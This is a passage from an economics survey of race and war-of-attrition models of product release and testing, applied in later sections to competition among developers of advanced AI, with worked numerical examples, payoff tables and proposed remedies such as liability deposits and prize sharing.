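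The effect is larger when the follower also benefits from the leader's delay. In a simplified version of Hendricks's model, the payoffs to leading and following start equal and grow at constant rates a and b, with a larger than b. If q is the probability that the rival is an imitator, neither firm will adopt during a share q^((a − b)/a) of the waiting period. If q is 5 per cent and the follower's payoff grows 80 per cent as fast as the leader's, this share is about 55 per cent.

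An experiment suggests that people behave more patiently than theory predicts for players who have no doubts about each other's motives. McKelvey and Palfrey, whose results Hendricks reports, had people play the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let the amount at stake grow. Without such doubts, the first player should end the game at once, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted well with a model in which players believe there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist who will not end the game first. The subjects played for modest stakes in a laboratory, so the result is weak evidence of how long a company would wait.

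In the two models, firms draw opposite conclusions from a rival's silence. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, a firm knows its rival is making progress and becomes more worried as time passes. A firm that doubts whether its rival can lead at all becomes less worried, because a capable rival would probably have moved by now. When a rival's products become ready at a constant rate, as in the simplest case of *Researcher's Dilemma*, the firm learns nothing from its rival's silence about what will happen next.

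### Does secrecy make firms rush?

The models give some support to the view that secrecy makes firms hurry less, although people often assume that firms working in secret will rush because they imagine a rival close behind. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) concludes that private information tends to reduce the loss of rents when rivals enter a race at secret times. But the effect of secrecy depends on what the firm would learn if it ended.

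Secrecy lengthens a firm's testing if the firm would otherwise learn that a rival is ready. The firm in the running example tests for 3.0 months when it faces a hidden rival with a hazard rate of 0.2, but only 0.91 months in an open race against a rival that is ready at the same time. News of a rival also hurried Charles Darwin, as Bobtcheff and colleagues recount. He wanted to give a complete account of his theory of evolution, but decided to publish a short sketch after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper in 1858 that contained much the same idea.

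If the firm's rivals are far behind, secrecy shortens its testing. Without a rival it would test for 4.6 months, so the same hidden threat makes it stop 1.6 months earlier than it safely could.

To see which effect is larger, suppose each firm could see when the other's product became ready, which still happens at a rate of 0.2 a month. The first firm to be ready would keep testing while its rival had nothing to release. Once the rival's product was ready, the rival would need 0.91 months of testing before it wanted to release first. The first firm would therefore release just before that point, or at 4.6 months if that came sooner.

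If rivals could see each other's progress, a firm would test for about 3.5 months on average, half a month longer than under secrecy. Yet the expected harm remaining at release would average about 22 in both cases. A firm could test for a long time when its rival was slow, but it would test only very briefly when both were ready at almost the same time, and such short tests leave most of the faults in place.

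This differs from Hopenhayn and Squintani's result because the firms in their model would always rather lead than follow, even with an innovation that has barely improved. A rival that has only just started is then already a threat, and seeing its progress leads firms to release even earlier. In the running example, a firm with an untested product would rather follow, so its rival can keep testing for a while without being preempted. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether competitors would release a product they have hardly tested.

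Secrecy about test results can cause delay in another way. The players in *Researcher's Dilemma* know that their ideas are worth developing, but *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, considers two players who receive separate signals about whether a risky project is good. If the signals are private, a player who is about to invest first has to consider that the other may have held back because of bad news. Winning the race is therefore a sign that the project may be worse than it looked, which is known as a winner's curse.

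The players respond by gathering more evidence and investing later. The delay does not make them better off, because competition still drives the expected net value of the investment to zero. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* adds that one player's research can lead the other to do more or less research, depending on how promising the project seemed at the start.

### Mistaken beliefs about a rival

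A firm acts on its estimate of the hazard rate, which may be wrong. Suppose a firm has no rival but believes it has one, with a hazard rate of release of 1 a month. It stops testing after 1.7 months instead of 4.6, and the expected harm at release is 43 instead of 10. The firm's expected payoff also falls by about 18.

The opposite mistake reduces the firm's expected payoff much less in this example. If the firm believes it is alone when the true rate is 1 a month, it plans to test for 4.6 months, and its rival will almost certainly release first. The firm then earns 27 as a follower, so its expected payoff is only about 3 lower than if it had known the true rate. If following were worth nothing, the reductions from both mistakes would be larger, about 35 and 10.

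A firm's exaggerated fear of a rival does not necessarily lead the rival to test less. Suppose firm B overestimates how often firm A's products become ready, and so tests each of its own for 1.7 months instead of 3.0. Each of B's products comes out 1.3 months earlier, but B still releases products at the same rate, so A has no reason to shorten its testing. In an open race, such a fear would lead both firms to undercut each other.

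## Waiting for the rival to go first

When following pays more than leading and waiting is costly, firms are in a war of attrition, and each holds back, hoping the other will release first.

### From animal contests to firms

The game comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) considered two animals that compete for a territory by displaying at each other without fighting. The animal that persists longer wins, but both lose time and energy until one retreats. A population in which every animal gave up after the same time would not be stable, because an animal that held out slightly longer would always win. If the usual time were very long, an animal that left at once would also do better. In the stable outcome, persistence varies at random, and an animal's chance of giving up in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the contest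 has lasted.

*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) works out the equilibria for any two players, including unequal ones. The main conditions are that the payoff from moving first falls over time and that, at any moment, a player earns more if the other moves first. Two firms with finished products meet these conditions once further testing costs more than it saves, provided that releasing second is worth more than releasing first.

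### How long two firms wait

Suppose both firms are alike and have reached that point. Write c for the monthly cost of waiting and F − L for the extra value of going second. In a short time dt, waiting costs a firm c·dt. There is a chance h·dt that its rival releases in that time, which would gain the firm F − L. A firm that chooses its date at random must be indifferent between releasing now and waiting a little longer, so

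c = h·(F − L), which gives h = c/(F − L).

If waiting costs $5 million a month and going second is worth $20 million more than going first, each firm releases at a hazard rate of 5/20 = 0.25 a month. Either firm can end the wait, so the combined rate is 0.5 and the first release comes after two months on average. The chance that neither has released after six months is 5 per cent.

Waiting gives each firm an even chance of releasing second, which adds 10 to its expected payoff, but two months of waiting reduces that payoff by 10. Both firms therefore expect to earn the same as if they had released at once. In a race, by contrast, competition lowers both firms' payoffs to that of the follower.

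If one release is enough to give all the other firms the benefits of following, the first release comes even later when there are more firms, because each can hope that another will go first. Three firms in the same position would each release at a rate of 0.125 per month, and the first release would take 2.7 months on average. With very many firms, it would take four months.

*The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) models a contest in which several firms may have to give up before it ends, and no firm knows how much the others value winning. When a market has room for only a few firms and those that leave have no further costs, the firms that value a place least leave at once, and the rest, one more than the market can hold, wait. In a dispute over a technical standard, firms go on losing money until the industry settles on one, even after they have given up on their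 own. In that case, how long a firm holds out does not depend on what the others do.

### When one firm gives way at once

In another equilibrium, firm A releases immediately because it expects B to hold out, and B holds out because it expects A to release. A earns no less than it would in the random equilibrium, and B gains the full 20. In other equilibria, A releases immediately with some probability, and otherwise both firms wait as before.

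A visible difference between the players can settle which of them gives way. Maynard Smith showed that this works even if the difference doesn't affect who would win a long contest, as when the later arrival at a territory always retreats. Habit might do the same among firms, since both may expect the firm that has usually launched first to do so again. A regulator that fixed the order of release would also end the wait and remove the reason to race.

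The prediction of delay therefore depends on the random equilibrium. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2019) notes that much of the literature has focused on this equilibrium, but it is less convincing when the firms differ. Each firm's release rate has to keep its rival indifferent between releasing and waiting, so it depends on the rival's costs and gains. If following is worth 40 to A and 20 to B, A releases at a rate of 0.25 and B at only 0.125. A would then go first two times out of three, even though it has more to gain from following. Hendricks and colleagues also find that such equilibria are unlikely to exist between unequal players when the game has a fixed end.

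A firm's announced plans are weak evidence of how long it will wait. Maynard Smith pointed out that if contestants lost nothing by making threats, every contestant would claim that it would go on forever. One that truthfully revealed it would soon give up would only encourage its opponent to outlast it. He cites a study of Siamese fighting fish that fits this reasoning, in which contests varied greatly in length and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end.

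### Why second place can be better

A follower can learn from the leader's accidents by checking its own product for the same faults before releasing it. The first release may also show whether the technology is any good. Huberts (2016), in *Optimal timing of technology adoption by incumbents*, describes a model by Hoppe in which a new technology is either good or bad, and firms learn which when one of them adopts it. In this model, firms prefer to adopt late when they think the technology is probably bad.

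Huberts finds that moving second can be better even when there is nothing to learn. In the case studied, two firms sell the same product and can each switch to a new one. If the new product is only slightly better and a poor substitute for the old, each firm would rather let the other switch and keep the old market to itself. Larger improvements generally lead to a race.

Cheap imitation has a similar effect. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models two firms that can enter a growing market, where the second pays a different entry cost from the first. If imitation is cheap, the firms are in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to enter, but if it is expensive they race. Suppose demand has no trend and a volatility of 22 per cent a year, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and a firm alone in the market earns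 two and a half times what each of two competitors would. The paper's payoff formulas then imply a war of attrition if imitating costs less than about 64 per cent of what innovating does. Raising volatility to 37 per cent moves the boundary to about 68 per cent, so greater uncertainty about demand makes waiting slightly more likely.

Billette de Villemeur and colleagues illustrate the difference with drugs and vaccines. Without patents, competitors can copy many drugs cheaply. Vaccines are harder to copy because much of the difficulty is in production details that competitors can't learn from the finished product, and a second supplier has to run its own clinical trials. In their model, a rule that makes copying more expensive brings the first product to market sooner. Firms do best when the cost of copying leads them neither to race nor to wait.

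Regulators, courts and customers may also have no settled way of dealing with the first product of a new kind. The leader then pays to answer the regulator's questions, defend against the first lawsuits and persuade doubtful buyers, while the follower can design its product around the results. In medicine, researchers have measured both slower approval for pioneers and learning from rivals' failures. But the leader gains an advantage if it can persuade regulators to write rules that suit its own product.

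Smirnov and Wait show that one firm may want to lead while its rival wants to follow. In that case, neither has to wait for the other.

### From waiting to racing

Testing can turn a war of attrition into a race, because the better the leader tests its product, the fewer accidents a follower can learn from.

Suppose in the running example that a follower avoids all the harm remaining in the leader's product, 100·e^(−0.5t), but loses a fixed amount of sales by coming second. Following is better until the remaining harm falls to the value of the lost sales, and leading is better after that. The table omits the case where both release late together.

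| Sales lost by coming second | Leading becomes better after (months) | First release (months) | Expected harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 40 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.4 on average | 6.7 on average |
| 0 | Never | 6.1 on average | 5 on average |

A firm with no rival would release after 4.6 months of testing. If releasing second loses a firm more than 10 in sales, leading becomes better than following before that date. The firms then race, and one releases as soon as leading is worth as much as following. If the loss is less than 10, both firms still prefer to follow at 4.6 months. They then wait for each other, so rivalry makes the testing period longer.

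The extra testing is more than the firms would choose for themselves, but it can benefit the public if they do not bear all the harm they cause. A firm that bears half the harm stops testing after 3.2 months when it has no rival, leaving an expected harm of 20. If two such firms lose no sales by coming second, the first release comes after 4.7 months on average and the remaining harm averages 10, the same as a single firm would leave if it bore all the harm. The public gets this benefit only if the firms use the extra time to test, and they have less reason to do so if they expect to learn the same things from the leader's accidents.

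With lost sales of 5, one firm is certain to release before the game turns into a race at 6.0 months. As F − L shrinks towards zero, a firm has less reason to wait, and the release rate rises without limit. Steg and Thijssen find that this certainty disappears when the values of the two roles change randomly, so their firms can wait for a time and still end up racing. Before a race starts, a firm will also release at a lower market value than it would require without a rival, because the race might start before the market improves.

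Incentives can also shift from racing to waiting. Hendricks and colleagues describe a model of technology adoption in which it is better to lead at first and to follow later. Firms have reason to pre-empt each other in the early period, so they may never reach the later one.

### Waiting to stop a dangerous development

Firms that would like to stop developing something dangerous can also end up in a war of attrition. Suppose each of two firms is willing to stop if the other does, but wants to stop second so that it ends up with the more advanced technology. Each then keeps developing while it waits for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that this can happen when firms take time to find out that a rival has stopped.

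The earlier numbers also fit this case. If each month of development earns a firm 5 and carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each firm 1,000, continuing costs each firm a net 5 a month. If stopping second is worth 20 more than stopping first, each firm stops at a rate of 0.25 a month, and the first stop comes after about two months. Those two months add about a 2 per cent chance of disaster, whereas the same wait before releasing a product made it no more dangerous and perhaps safer.

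A firm that has stopped is still exposed to the danger that the others create. It is like a firm that has conceded a dispute over standards but keeps losing money until the dispute ends. If Klemperer and Bulow's result for such disputes also holds here, the first of several developers to stop may not lead the others to stop any sooner.

### An accident that brings regulation on everyone

Suppose the first serious accident with a product will lead to strict regulation of every firm that makes it. A follower could then learn from the leader's accident but would still face the regulation.

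Two firms are deciding when to release, and each would lose 5 in sales by coming second. When the leader bore all the harm from an accident, the first release came after 5.4 months on average. If an accident costs the leader just as much as before, but four-fifths of that cost comes from regulation that costs the follower the same amount, coming second saves a firm only 20·e^(−0.5t) in expected harm when the first release is at t months. This saving falls to 5, the same as the lost sales, after 2.8 months, so the firms race and the first release comes then. The expected harm is 25 for the leader and another 20 for its rival. Sharing the harm has therefore cut the testing period by about half.

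If new regulations exempted products already on sale, firms would have a further reason to release first. If the regulations instead applied equally to all products but took the follower's better design into account, releasing second would regain some of its value.

The prospect of regulation after an accident can make firms slower to stop development voluntarily. Regulation would bind them all, so no firm would have to fall behind by stopping first, and an accident would cost each firm less than a disaster that destroyed its business. If an accident cost each firm 600 instead of 1,000, carrying on would cost a net 1 a month, and each firm would stop at a rate of only 0.05 a month. The first voluntary stop would take ten months on average, and the chance that an accident came first would rise from about 2 to about 9 per cent. If an accident cost each firm less than 500, development would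 earn more each month than the expected loss, and neither firm would stop until regulation forced it to.

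## Does a danger shared by everyone deter early release?

When an accident brings regulation on every firm, a follower no longer escapes the harm by waiting. Some researchers think advanced AI could cause a far worse accident, in which a system that its developers cannot control ruins every competitor and much of the world. Models of such races differ on whether so large a danger would make firms delay release, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what a rival does while a firm waits.

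### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when e is 0 and as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

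Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The expected loss is the extra risk ε multiplied by the team's chance of winning, 1/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is larger than en, the team chooses full safety.

The paper also solves the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, its formulas give the following chances of disaster.

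| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

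The danger is never greater when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when they know some or all of them. If teams do know their own capability, learning their rivals' can increase or reduce the danger. When everyone's capability is known, the strongest team wins and can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e. A team with a small lead therefore takes large risks, but if enmity is low, even a modest lead is enough for full safety.

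In this model a worse disaster makes teams more careful, because enmity (e) measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. If winning is worth 60, losing 0 and a disaster −D, then e = 60/(60 + D). Raising D from 0 to 60 halves the enmity, and the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 per cent for two teams that know each other's capabilities. But the teams choose only how carefully to build the AI, and one of them always builds it, so the model cannot show whether the danger would stop them from releasing it at all.

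### How many firms, and with what resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competing firms affects safety. In the model, firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

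Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The critical size also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the industry is above or below that size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since each can then devote more to safety as well as to capability. Restricting resources in a concentrated industry could therefore make AGI more dangerous, even though it would arrive later.

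In the same model, a firm can gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one firm acting alone, because rivals only partly slow down in response and most of the benefit requires a rule that binds every lab.

In Gan's model, labs choose how much computing power to put into making their AI systems more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance at the prize, and the lab bears only part of the danger it adds. If the labs stop competing for the prize but still ignore the harm to each other, over 90 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule disappears. The figure falls to 69 per cent in a less dangerous scenario, and is lower still if the calculation first removes the labs' disregard for harm to each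 other. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce an assumed level of research, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players whose activity threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can be an equilibrium.

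### How the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a bleaker conclusion: however large a shared catastrophe would be, it does not deter players from releasing first. The model has two players, which could be countries or firms. Write V for the value of the technology, I for the cost of releasing it and π for the probability that it is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The follower receives a share S of the value if the technology is safe. The payoffs from leading and following are

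L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds the pre-emption threshold,

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π).

A player that considered only whether its own release was worth the risk would require L to be positive. That gives the survival threshold,

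V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Suppose releasing costs 10, the follower gets nothing, the technology has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player D = 100. Then V_P is 20 and V_S is 120. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because players there may rush to release even though the leader expects a loss. If D doubles to 200, V_S rises to 220 but V_P stays at 20, so the region grows. With D at 100, a planner that counted both players' losses would require a value of 220 before releasing.

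The cancellation depends on both players losing the same amount in a catastrophe, and on the rival's product being no safer than one's own. If the technology is worth 60, leading is worth −30 and following −50. Following would also be worth −30 if the follower would lose only 60 in a catastrophe, or if the rival's product had a 70 per cent chance of being safe. In either case, the player would have no reason to pre-empt.

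The probability of catastrophe still affects the choice between leading and following, although its size cancels out. With V at 60, leading beats following only if the technology has more than a one-in-six chance of being safe. Below that, the leader's chance of winning anything is too small to justify the cost of release.

The model also assumes that a follower cannot use what it learns from the leader's release. This is reasonable for a catastrophe that ends the contest, but not for a lesser accident. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider firms that may either race to release or wait to learn from a rival's experience. They find that firms are more likely to race to release too early when their technologies are more similar.

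### If nobody releases

The players can also both hold back. At a value of 60, each player gets 0 if both wait, −30 if it leads and −50 if it follows. A player that expects its rival to wait therefore does better by waiting too, but one that expects its rival to release does better by going first. Racing and mutual waiting are both equilibria.

Tan does not work through this case, but the result follows from the published payoffs. The shared danger, D, is the same whether a player or its rival releases first, so it gives the player no reason to let the rival go first. It does count against releasing first when the alternative is that nobody releases, because only a release exposes the players to the catastrophe.

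Whether a player does better by releasing first depends on p, the probability that its rival will release if the player waits, as the player judges it. When D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 100, waiting is worth −50p, so releasing first is better only if p is above 60 per cent. The table keeps V at 60 and varies only D.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Leading | Following | Nobody releases | Going first pays if the rival's chance of releasing is above |
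|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | −10 | 0 | Any level |
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 0 | 60% |
| 200 | −80 | −100 | 0 | 80% |
| 1,000 | −480 | −500 | 0 | 96% |

Leading is worth 20 more than following in every row, as Tan's result requires, but a larger catastrophe still deters a player that has some hope its rival will wait. The "suicide region" is exactly the range in which leading is worth more than following but less than nobody releasing. A larger D widens this range, in which players may race at a loss but could also both hold back.

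A "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals how dangerous the technology is, could therefore slow the race even without new rules, though Tan predicts that it would not. If it raised both players' estimate of D from 20 to 100, mutual waiting would become possible. Each player would still need some reason to expect the other to wait.

Mutual waiting may also fail if the players expect the technology to become safer. Once π reaches about 0.69, the leader breaks even, while the follower still loses about 31. Each player then wants to release first, and if both foresee this, they start undercutting each other again, which can prevent a joint late release. Waiting is more secure if the players agree beforehand on how to release the technology and share the gains.

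### Whether the rival will release anyway

Tan responds to hopes of restraint by arguing that the race has already begun, so the rival will accelerate by default and a player can no longer deter it. On this view, a player that waits either loses to a successful rival or suffers the catastrophe the rival causes. In the table above, this amounts to assuming that p is close to 100 per cent, which makes racing the better choice even when D is very large. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends as much on a belief about the rival as on the cancellation of D.

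In a comparison with nuclear deterrence, Tan gives waiting a value of about zero, because both sides survive while neither attacks. With the numbers used here, the threshold for a first strike would be 120 and would rise with D. The AI case differs because waiting is assumed to end in the rival's release.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model an earlier decision, in which two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If the first-mover advantage exceeds the perceived cost of going faster, both are likely to accelerate, and they can get stuck doing so even though both would gain by slowing together. If the cost exceeds the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation is also stable.

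When countries cooperate in that model, both develop AGI at the baseline pace, which produces a less dangerous system. Exactly one country always builds AGI, even when they cooperate. The shared danger can support restraint here because it depends on the countries' choices. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise concludes that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

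The disagreement is partly about which simple game describes the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each player would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states competing to build superintelligence are in a trust dilemma.

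*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when a shared danger deters a player from building. If winning is worth W and catastrophe is a loss of D, building alone is worse than nobody building once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. The harm from losing to a rival does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses if nobody builds. Fear of losing does matter to a player that doubts the other will hold back.

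That doubt may depend partly on the player's own behaviour. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a player that treats the rival's release as inevitable may make that release more likely. These arguments all rest on assumed payoffs and do not measure how likely AI developers think their rivals are to wait.

Tan allows that better information could change the outcome. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not release for a long time, a player could ignore that rival and wait until release was worth the risk. The danger would return near the end of development, when a player that saw its rival about to succeed might rush to release an unsafe system. Monitoring would therefore work better with an arrangement that gave the loser part of the prize.

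### A developer that thinks itself safer

Some developers say they have to be at the frontier because their rivals would be less careful. Tan cites statements of this kind by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If a player thinks its own product has a higher chance of being safe, π_self, than its rival's, π_rival, the catastrophe no longer cancels. With the whole prize going to the leader, the advantage of leading becomes

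L − F = π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the players most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race. If D is 100 and a player puts its own chance at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50, the premium is 10. That cancels the whole cost of release, so leading beats following no matter how little the technology is worth.

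Mutual waiting is still possible under this belief, but it breaks down more easily. At a value of 60, leading is now worth −14, still worse than nobody releasing. But the player will go first if it thinks its rival has more than a 28 per cent chance of releasing, down from 60 per cent. Even an enormous catastrophe raises this threshold only to 80 per cent, whereas it approaches 100 per cent if the player thinks both products are equally safe.

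If a developer is right that it is safer than its rival, and the rival would otherwise have released, going first does reduce the risk. But both developers may believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

### Making the leader pay

Tan's first remedy is a private liability that does not cancel because it falls only on the leader. When the leader takes the whole prize, a liability of 2D raises the pre-emption threshold to the planner's level. The liability is twice D because the leader's release endangers two players. In the example, a liability of 200 would raise V_P from 20 to 220.

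A much smaller liability could stop the race at a particular value of the technology. When the technology is worth 60, any liability above 40 makes leading worse than following, so a player would not go first even if it were sure that its rival was about to release. The liability needed rises with the technology's value, reaching 200 at a value of 220. It also depends on the chance of safety, but not on the size of the catastrophe, D, which cancels out. This makes the regulator's task easier.

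Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts and the firm. The leader would therefore deposit the money before release, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if it released a system without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's formula, the leader pays the liability only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but it would lose the deposit whenever it released without a certificate. So if the system had an even chance of being safe, a deposit half the size of the liability would have the same effect.

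The scheme depends on a certificate that is a good guide to safety and a regulator that can reach every competitor. Tan accepts that no firm or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and recommends the full rule mainly for serious accidents that people would survive. A smaller deposit would still discourage early release, but a player that expected to lose all its power if it lost the race might think early release was worth even a large deposit.

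### Sharing the prize

The other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize. To raise the pre-emption threshold to the planner's level, the follower's share has to be at least

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is about 45 per cent in the example. Again, less would be enough at a lower value. If the technology is worth 60, a share of just over a third removes the reason to pre-empt.

The right share depends on D and π, which nobody can observe. Tan suggests erring on the high side, because a late release only postpones benefits while an early one could be disastrous. But if the share is one half, the follower always does better than the leader by an amount equal to the cost of release, so the players could end up in a war of attrition even after release has become worth the risk to both.

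Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask whether firms would agree to a windfall clause, a promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits, in their version to good causes. They add the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where it lowers enmity because a firm that values the causes its rival would fund minds losing to that rival less.

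Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, μ is 1, and each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. Both promise that the winner will give half the prize to causes they like fairly well. Each firm would consider the whole prize going to those causes only 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, the promise lowers the chance of disaster from 67 per cent to 49 per cent and raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.28, even though the winner gives away half its prize. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the competition is more dangerous, and seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead.

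A firm might still prefer to let its rivals make the promise while it kept its own profits. The paper's solution is for the clause to take effect only if every competitor signs. Making sure the winner pays is harder, since a firm with such powerful technology might be able to obstruct the courts. If its rivals expect that, the promise gives them little reason to slow down.

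## Slowing and stopping when rivals can respond

A promise to share the prize changes what firms earn when a race ends. Firms could also slow down during the race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to make enforceable.

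Three working papers from 2026 examine when firms that care only about their own profits would hold back. In each, a disaster would end every firm's profits. This shared loss does not cancel out as it does in Tan, because firms that hold back can reduce the danger instead of leaving a rival to cause it.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed, and each decides when to stop permanently. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is developing, the hazard rate of a disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Using the technology is safe, so once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

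Developing for a moment longer raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage but puts them all at risk. So if its rival has already stopped, a firm continues as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find two limits on how far the technology goes. The lower limit is how far a firm would take it if the rival had never developed anything. The upper limit is the point at which a firm level with its rival would no longer find it worth the risk to pull ahead while the rival stood still.

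The gap between these limits can be large. In one of the paper's examples, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 a year, and a firm that is a year ahead takes 73 per cent of the market. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year.

| Stopping point | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common date for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% |
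| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

If firm A stops at the upper limit and firm B sees this at once, B will stop too, because the two are level and pulling ahead is no longer worth the danger. A can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger without putting it behind. If A carried on, the extra profit would not justify the risk even in the best case, where B stood still.

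Before the upper limit, a firm that saw a rival at the same stage stop would keep developing to get ahead. If firms can see immediately when a rival stops, the race therefore cannot continue indefinitely, but it can still last a long time. In one equilibrium of this example, both firms develop for 3.5 years, although both would be better off stopping after one year.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

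A rival may not notice at once that a firm has stopped. Until it does, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both keep developing until a disaster occurs.

One example is a technology so dangerous that each firm would prefer to stop immediately if the other did too. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25. The hazard rate is 1 a year and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Racing forever is worth 1.2 years of current profit to each firm, whereas stopping together is worth 10. A firm that stops alone gets 0.7 if its rival never finds out.

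By the paper's formula, stopping first beats racing forever as long as the rival takes less than 15 years on average to learn of it. That limit is surprisingly long, given that disaster would strike after one year on average, but racing is worth so little here that even a small chance of the rival finding out in time makes stopping worthwhile. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the limit would be seven years, so a less dangerous technology requires faster detection.

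When news travels faster than this, each firm would still rather stop second. This leads to a war of attrition, in which both firms lose as long as neither stops. The war is short when detection is fast, because the firm that stops second gains only the extra profit it earns before it learns that its rival has stopped and stops too.

### Doubts about the rival's rationality

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational and will stop when that is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. They use "trust" to mean how strongly a firm believes that its rival is rational, and they find three ranges of trust.

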